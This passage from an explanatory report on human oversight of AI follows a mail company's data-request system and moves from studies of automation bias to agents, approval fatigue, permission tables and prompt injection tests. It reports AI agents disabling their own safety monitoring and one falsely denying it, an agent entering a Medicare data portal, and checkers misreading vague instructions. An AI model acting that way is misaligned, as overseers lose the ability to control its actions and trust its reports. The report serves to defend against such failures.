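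Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest why a warning had so little effect. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the system could. But they said they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends monitoring results continuously and giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

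### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time at two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues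 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI can make people less careful. In his model, a reviewer makes the effort to find the right answer herself only if the machine is likely enough to be wrong. Otherwise, she follows the machine. Suppose a clerk at the mail company thinks flags are worth checking if at least 10 percent of them are false alarms. At 22 percent, she checks every flag and catches every false alarm. If the provider improves the system until only 8 percent are false alarms, she stops checking and misses every false alarm.

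He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI that was right about 75, about 85 or 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent system and judged slightly better, though the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. On average, recruiters with AI did better than those without.

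In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) estimates from the paper's tables that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker system and 74.4 percent with the better one. If they had accepted everything the better system recommended, they would have been right 85 percent of the time. These recruiters lost about ten percentage points by rejecting good advice, although the paper's title warns of people falling asleep. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between users of the two systems would replicate, because it only just passed the usual test of significance and the instructions described the systems in different words as well as different numbers.

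Most of this research predates the widespread use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed.

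Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that clerks may be more useful reading scanned letters, which the system reads badly, than rechecking every flag.

These averages are not enough to decide whether a company should keep its reviewers, because they give no extra weight to rare outputs that would cause great harm. Stopping such outputs may be the main reason for having a reviewer. But a company should not list human review as a safeguard until it has compared results with and without it.

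### Telling good advice from bad

People can override an AI often without being good at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials. Out of every 1,000 trials, they overrode wrong advice in 97 and right advice in 208. They also accepted wrong advice in 153, so at least 361 decisions were wrong. If they had accepted all the advice, 250 would have been wrong.

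A more useful figure is the gap between how often reviewers reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Someone who rejects advice at random has a gap of zero. With one interface, participants rejected 44 percent of wrong advice and 32 percent of right advice, a gap of 12 points. With another, they rejected 35 percent of wrong advice and 23 percent of right advice, so the gap was almost the same. Participants accepted more advice with the second interface but were hardly better at telling which advice was wrong.

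Written explanations can even narrow the gap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Sometimes they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right in 16 of every 20 cases, and sometimes they also saw its reasoning. The tutors' results were:

| What the tutors saw | Right where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right | Right overall |
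|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 48% | 25% | 70% |
| AI answer | 34% | 21% | 70% |
| AI answer and written reasoning | 25% | 16% | 73% |

The reasoning persuaded tutors whether it was right or wrong. They rejected fewer correct answers but also caught fewer errors, and the gap shrank from 23 points with no AI answer to 9 with the reasoning. Across all participants, the reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, and it raised the tutors' time per case from about 6 to 10 seconds. The other adults followed the AI more than the tutors did, and were right slightly more often overall but caught fewer of its errors. So a company that compares reviewers only by overall accuracy could pick the ones who are worse at catching AI errors.

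Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin diseases, then showed them a language model's answers with its sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

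In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases with apparent support may have been harder. Even so, a clerk who sees the system quote a sentence from a message should read the rest of the message.

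People sometimes rely too little on AI. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of quiz problems, students more often ignored a correct AI suggestion and got the answer wrong than followed an incorrect one.

People may also react too little to a system's record of errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. As the number of failures rose, the average bid fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents. The value of the chance would have fallen from 45 to 35 to 25 cents if the tool had succeeded as often as in the demonstration. However, participants had to write their own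 instructions and may have doubted that they could get the same results.

The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants learned which attempts had failed, so the experiment measured their willingness to use the tool, not their ability to catch errors.

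### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS warns organisations against expecting too much of reviewers. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which the EDPS published in September 2025, lists 12 flawed assumptions and gives an example of each:

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will work under the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
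| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI suggested the wrong category |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
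| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers had no power to change how an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override its automatic controls |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time and guidance, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
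| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a risk score for domestic violence |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian |
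| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff, working to volume targets, sent out debt notices without proper review |

The examples are well-known failures, so they show that an assumption can be wrong but not how often it is. The experiments give broader support to three of the EDPS's objections: automation influences people's judgement, combining people and machines often works less well than expected, and explanations can mislead. The experiments also qualify the second objection, because people who are better than the AI at a task usually do improve the result.

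Training would mainly help reviewers who do not know what to do, but it cannot give a Polish job adviser more time or permission to override the system. The *TechDispatch* also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

### Does training help?

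The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

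Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

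Twenty hours of training did not remove the effect of wrong advice. Because both groups were trained, the trial does not show whether training reduced that effect. Untrained physicians given the same flawed recommendations might have scored 65 percent, or the same 73 percent. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training by comparing trained people with an untrained group. The study assigned 274 US adults either to a 15-minute training game or, for the untrained group, to a video about the history of AI. Players of the game act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating model answers, and choosing between two responses to earn a reward. Everyone then talked to an AI agent that asked for a charity donation,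 tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, and their odds of doing what the agent wanted were 42 percent lower. But their literacy scores did not explain the lower odds, so a questionnaire about AI literacy may not predict behaviour well. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduced persuasion for good causes as well as bad ones. They did not test whether players could recognise a wrong answer, or whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

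Studies of training for students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper co-authored by Aru, which found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

This evidence gives little reason to expect a general AI course to make people much better at catching errors. A course can also make reviewers more suspicious of everything, so that they reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. The mail company can check whether a course helps by training half its clerks first, then giving all the clerks the same test cases. The course has worked if the trained clerks reject more wrong flags than the untrained clerks do, without also rejecting more correct ones.

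### Judging before seeing the output

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists several remedies researchers have studied, including asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. The tutors' results suggest why this could help. When the AI was wrong, tutors were right 48 percent of the time if they had not seen its answer and 34 percent if they had.

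Suppose a company has tutors judge 20 cases unaided and then compares their answers with the AI's. At these rates, the tutors and the AI would disagree on six cases, and the AI would be wrong in two of them. A second look at those six could therefore catch two of the AI's four errors. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and it only works if whoever takes the second look can tell which answer is right.

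Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer does not protect reviewers from its errors if they can then drop their own judgement. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered before seeing the model's answer, but still gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so answering first may still have helped. The mail company could record the reviewer's first judgement and have a colleague settle any disagreement with the system. This takes more time than approving flags, so it makes most sense for a sample of messages, or for those that mention a threat.

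### Practice with feedback

The best evidence that feedback helps comes from a setting where AI checked people's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians whose software warned them about possible mistakes during a visit. The share of visits in which the software's first check raised a red alert fell from 45 percent at the start of the study to 35 percent by the end, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent for clinicians who did not see the warnings. Those who saw the warnings had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

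They became better at their own work, but not necessarily at catching an AI system's errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did practise with their AI system. They judged four applications without it, then eight with it, and received feedback on those eight, but they still rejected too much good advice. A few practice cases may therefore not be enough. Every week, the mail company could show each clerk the flags she judged wrongly, with an expert's reason for the correct answer.

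### Seeded cases for reviewers

The company already sends invented requests through the mail to test the system. It can test its clerks in a similar way by placing messages with known answers among the flagged mail. Some should be false alarms and some genuine requests, because a clerk who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose two clerks each receive 20 of both kinds:

| | False alarms rejected | Genuine requests rejected | Gap |
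|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 70 points |
| Clerk B | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 30 points |

Clerk B catches more of the system's errors but would discard more than half of the genuine requests. With only 20 cases of each kind, small differences between clerks could easily be due to chance, so the company should collect results over several months before judging anyone.

The trial in Pakistan used the same principle when it planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so seeded cases can measure how well reviewers do. None of these experiments tested whether seeded cases also keep reviewers alert, but Dell'Acqua's model gives a reason to think they might. The clerk who checks flags only when at least 10 percent are false alarms would stop checking at 8 percent. Six extra false alarms among 230 flagged messages would raise the share to just over 10 percent, and she would start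 again. Real clerks do not calculate like this, but they may pay more attention if they know that some of the errors are tests.

### Rotation and the loss of skill

The case for rotating reviewers between tasks rests more on reasoning than on these experiments. People get bored, and a new reader may notice what a colleague has stopped seeing. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters sped up during their session but were about as accurate in the second half of the scored applications as in the first. However, they worked for only about an hour, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a clerk would be after reading flagged mail for eight months.

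Rotation can also preserve skills that people lose when they stop doing the work themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested people over four weeks. They judged false items better with a chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy fell from one session to the next, by about 3.5 percentage points when measured before they used the chatbot and by 7.7 points when measured afterwards. Tiredness may explain part of the larger decline, and spotting misinformation is not the same as professional work.

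The primary care clinicians also worked with AI, but they improved over time. This may be because their software commented on work they had already done, while the chatbot helped people reach their judgement. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

Losing a skill does not always matter. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators, which made people slower at mental arithmetic. This did little harm because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. Language models are less reliable and can replace much broader skills, including the critical judgement people need to check them. The mail company already needs its clerks to practise reading unsorted mail in case it has to suspend the system. If it adds seeded requests to the practice mail, it can also see whether they are losing the skill.

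### From single outputs to whole systems

Most of these experiments tested people who judge one case at a time, often within seconds and with the AI's answer in front of them. A manager deciding whether to keep a system running has figures for hundreds of cases and days to think, and can ask a colleague or order another test. The experiments therefore do not show how often managers approve faulty systems.

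These studies show what managers can expect of the reviewers they rely on. The tutors caught between a quarter and a third of the AI's errors once they could see its answers. When the physicians had been right to begin with, they resisted the AI's wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. If a risk assessment assumes that clerks will catch nearly every mistake, the manager should ask for test results that support this.

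Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew of a general fault in the system, having read that it could lead them to discriminate, but the system still influenced their choices. A manager who discovers a bias should therefore not expect that warning staff will solve it. Loyalty to their employer may affect managers at least as much as it affected the participants, particularly if they have promised a launch date.

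The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes closest to a manager's task, since participants judged a tool by its record. Their bids fell by only six cents when failures rose from one in ten to five in ten. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, but a manager without a fixed limit on failures might also treat a much worse result as only slightly worse. This is another reason to set acceptance criteria before the test.

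Managers also receive persuasive explanations, such as a supplier's summary or a monitoring report written by a language model. The experiments did not test whether these mislead managers as written reasoning misled tutors. A company can test this by giving its managers ten short reports and asking which systems they would approve. Five reports might contain a planted fault, such as a precision figure from a test in which half the messages were requests, or results for a model version no longer in use. The other five should be sound, so that a manager cannot do well by rejecting every report.

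## What changes when the system acts on its own?

The mail company's system sorts messages, and a person decides what to do about each request. Suppose the provider offers an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions it chooses itself. The agent would recognise a request, work out who sent it, search six databases for that customer's data, write the answer and send it. If the customer asked for deletion, it would delete the data too. Clerks could no longer protect customers by checking the finished output, because by then the agent might have sent one customer's data to another or deleted the wrong customer's data.

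### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 20 steps without an error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The system would need to be right 99.7 percent of the time at each step to get through all 20 steps 95 percent of the time. Suppose the mail agent takes eight steps per request and gets each right 99 percent of the time. It would handle about 92 percent of requests without an error, and about 15 of the month's 200 requests would go wrong.

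Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may correct some of them itself, for example by repeating a failed search. If the mail agent corrected half of its errors, only about eight requests a month would go wrong. Other errors affect every later step. If the agent picks the wrong Maria Schmidt in the second step, it can carry out the remaining six steps correctly but for the wrong person. A reviewer who checked those six steps one by one would find no fault, so she would have to compare the result with the original letter to find the error.

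Repeating the whole task is the most thorough check, but it can take days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

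Few offices could use an agent that fails half the time. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour's worth of work, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would reach 95 percent only on tasks of about two hours:

27 × ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 2

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. It also comes largely from software tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when METR asked them to design new tests for AI (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the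 designs useful.

Some actions also cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using the company's models. Only 0.8 percent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. By contrast, the mail agent would end every request by sending a letter that nobody can take back. Anthropic had a Claude model classify the actions one at a time, so the count could miss harm that several harmless-looking actions cause together.

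### Approval from habit

One safeguard is to make the agent ask before every action. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worked this way by default until August 2026. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

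Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which is better evidence. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Developers at work might be more careful, since the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. But developers might also be less careful, since the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them.

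Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing permissions for commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users tend to give an agent more freedom but interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between two messages from the user), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, but they may also give the agent harder tasks that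 go wrong more often. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not count the times when a user should have interrupted but did not.

People looked harder at plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of these rejections will have been about taste, not danger, but someone who reads a plan at least has to consider where the work is going. If the mail agent asked before each of its eight steps, the data protection team would receive 1,600 approval requests a month, or about 80 per working day. If it asked once per case, the team would receive about ten a day and could spend five minutes on each, or 17 hours a month.

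### What the manager decides in advance

Nobody can usefully review every step an agent takes, so the manager has to settle most questions before it starts. She begins with the data and tools it may use. The mail agent needs to read customer records but not the payroll. It should send mail only from one mailbox, and only to addresses the company already has on file.

These limits also protect against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to an agent in material it reads. Anyone who writes to the mail company can try this. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code with an automatic check. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if the repetitions added nothing new, the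 rate could be as high as about 4 percent. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomes the results but wants independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone tricked them.

Next, the manager decides which actions need approval. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files freely and edit files within a project, where users can review the changes, but sends riskier actions through a check. The mail company can sort the agent's actions in a similar way, by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse it:

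| Action | Level of approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a case, search a verified customer's records | Agent acts alone | Changes no customer data; the log shows every search |
| Confirm receipt, ask for proof of identity | Agent acts, officer samples afterwards | A wrong letter causes little harm |
| Correct a name or address | Clerk approves first | An impostor could take over the account |
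| Send a copy of the data | Clerk approves first | Nobody can recall a letter to the wrong person |
| Delete data | Clerk approves first, and the data stay locked for 14 days before erasure | The company can still undo a mistake |
| Refuse a request | Data protection officer decides | It affects the sender's legal rights |
| Answer a message that mentions a threat or violence | Data protection officer takes over | A mistake could put someone in danger |
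| Change its own permissions, the log or the alerts | Technically impossible for the agent | The company needs these to control the agent |

Deletion is reversible during the 14-day lock, and the organisation can still meet the legal deadline if the clerk approves within about two weeks. Staff cannot see the locked data, so an address that a customer wants removed disappears from her account straight away.

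Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An impostor could ask the company to correct an address and, a week later, to send a copy of the data there. A clerk might approve both requests. The company therefore needs a rule for the combination, for example that the officer must approve sending any copy of data soon after a change of address.

The approval screen should show the customer's original message, the account the agent has chosen, the evidence that both belong to the same person, and the records it will send or delete. It should leave out the agent's argument for the plan, because written reasoning made tutors in an earlier experiment less likely to catch an AI's mistakes. The company can test the clerks by slipping in plans with deliberate errors, such as one that matches a letter to another customer with the same name. If the clerks caught dangerous plans as rarely as Anthropic's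 testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop about three in 20.

The log should record what the agent read, changed and sent, when it did so, which version of the model was running and who approved the action. The databases and the mail server should write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it. For deletions, the log should contain the customer number and the database but not the deleted data, because otherwise the company would keep data the customer had asked it to delete.

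The officer then samples finished cases. Checking them is much faster than repeating the work if the company invents a few customers, places their records in known databases and submits requests under their names. If an invented customer has records in five databases and the agent's answer covers four, the officer sees the error in minutes. She should sample real deletions every week, before the 14 days are over.

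Finally, the manager has to decide how to stop the agent. A mail sorter can stop at any moment, but an agent that stops halfway through deleting a customer's records leaves them in three of the six databases. The company should decide which tasks the agent may finish and who completes the others. The reliable way to stop the agent is to withdraw its access to the databases and the mailbox, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

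Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code's checker returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The mail company expects about three deletions per working day, so it could have the agent pause whenever it reaches ten in a day. If the cause is harmless, such as a template letter published by a consumer group, a clerk can let the agent resume within minutes.

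### Instructions that agents take as permission

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine programming work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One was told not to send messages during a search and treated this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor to make a program match an example, then told the user it had not done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software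 with monitoring off.

A manager can draw practical conclusions without knowing the cause. Whoever instructed the first agent probably meant chat messages to colleagues and never thought of security alerts. In one similar misunderstanding in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of code), and it began deleting copies on the shared server that the user may have wanted to keep. At the mail company, an instruction to "clear the backlog by Friday" could lead an agent to close cases without answering them or skip the identity check.

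An instruction should therefore state what the agent may change, what it must leave alone and when it has to ask. The company also needs a short list of things that no everyday instruction can change, including the log, the alerts, the identity check and the approval levels. Anthropic gives its automatic checker the useful principle that anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The false denial shows why a manager should not accept an agent's own report as evidence that it followed the rules.

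An organisation may also learn only months later that an AI agent has entered its systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. For about three months, the people responsible for the data could not examine the damage or warn anyone. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

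Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the data protection authority. A supplier that processes data on the company's behalf must inform the company without undue delay. The mail company can set a specific deadline in its contract, such as 24 hours, and require the provider to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

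Inside the company, how quickly a mistake must be reported depends on how long it can still be undone. The officer has to hear about a wrong deletion well before the 14 days run out. If a letter goes to the wrong person, she should hear the same day, while she may still be able to get it back unopened. If an agent tries to change its permissions or alerts, she needs to hear within the hour, because from then on the figures she receives may be incomplete.

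### Official guidance for agents

Official guidance for agents is recent and voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, define checkpoints that require human approval, test and control the agent throughout its life, and inform and train users. It acknowledges that automation bias makes these checkpoints less effective.

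In the same month, the ICO examined agents' use of personal data in a report in its Tech Futures series, which explores new technology and is not formal guidance. Organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. Because agents' tasks are open-ended, organisations may be tempted to define their purposes for using the data too broadly or to give an agent more data than it needs.

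For the mail agent, Singapore's framework leads fairly directly to a table of approval levels. The ICO's approach raises a question that the table could hide, namely whether the agent should always be able to open every customer's records. The agent has to search widely to find everything about one person, but it doesn't need to see other customers' records. The IT department could build a search tool that accepts one verified customer number and returns only the matching records.

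Neither document specifies how many approvals a person can handle in a day or how many errors are acceptable, so the company again has to set its own limits.

### Can a second AI model do the checking?

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. The testers rejected only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so adding human approval to the checker would have raised the share blocked by just over half a percentage point.

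The checker did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions at work, and an earlier version of the checker missed about nine of them (17 percent). With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. OpenAI's agents made the same mistake, so a second model is least dependable where the first has already misread a vague instruction.

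A checker that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more of the actions it should block. Anthropic's checker works in two stages. A quick first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of overstepping ones. A slower second stage reconsidered the blocked actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. That may suit a programmer who wants to work without interruptions. A company whose system deletes customers' data might prefer to use only the stricter first stage and have clerks review the extra blocked actions.

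Anthropic sells both the agent and the checker, and it chose most of the tests. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and reports serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. A model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

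Recognising a dangerous command is also easier than judging quality. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But models often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and some favoured longer answers that merely repeated themselves. Newer models may have smaller biases like these, but the models in Epoch AI's November test still favoured their own work, Hong reported.

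A checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the mail agent made a serious error in ten of its 200 monthly cases, a checker that catches 89 percent of errors would miss about one a month. If the checker ran on a similar model and made the same mistake in half of those ten cases, it would miss between five and six. Using a model from another supplier may help, though models trained on similar texts can still fail in similar ways. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker also helps. Anthropic does this so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and found that the checker performed worse when it could read the agent's comments and the results of the agent's actions.

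People still have to test the checker before anyone relies on it. The mail company's data protection team could write 100 faulty plans and 100 sound ones. The test cases should include vague instructions, customers with the same name, and long, polite justifications for the wrong action. If the checker stops 89 of the faulty plans, the 95 percent interval for its recall, the share of faulty plans it stops, is about 81 to 94 percent. The team can use the sound plans to estimate how much work the checker would block for no reason. Where the checker grades letters, the company can check whether it agrees with two experts as often as they agree with each other. Somebody should also submit a few pairs of letters in both orders to see whether the order changes the checker's judgment.

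The team has to repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changes, and read a sample of what the checker lets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. At the mail company, the checker could replace the officer's sampling of routine confirmations fairly soon. For deletions and copies of data, it can read every plan before the clerk does and send back those with obvious mistakes, but the clerk still decides.

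## Who should have the power to stop a system?

The clerk who approves the mail agent's deletions will probably be held responsible if one is wrong. She did not choose the agent and cannot change it. If she suspects that it often picks the wrong customer, she can reject its plans one by one, but she has no power to switch it off.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold someone responsible for an accident when that person had little control over the system involved. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

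Elish bases the argument on well-known accidents and their press coverage. One is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters, quotes Elish's explanation that attention turns to the pilot because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the human could have malfunctioned. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the same pattern when a medical chatbot recommends a drug that a patient must not take, and people blame the nurse who was supposed to check its advice.

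A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and experiments have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews some of these experiments. In one, people who read about moral violations by AI attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

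Overseers may not recognise who or what controls a decision. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants guided a drone through ten critical situations, and a support system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than those with more options did.

A company can look for moral crumple zones before anything goes wrong by writing down, for each likely failure, who would have to answer for it and who could prevent it. If an unannounced update makes the mail system miss requests, the data protection team will have to explain the late answers, although only the provider or its host could have prevented the change. The team therefore needs the power to stop the system, and the company needs rights against the provider.

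### Who gets the job, and with what means

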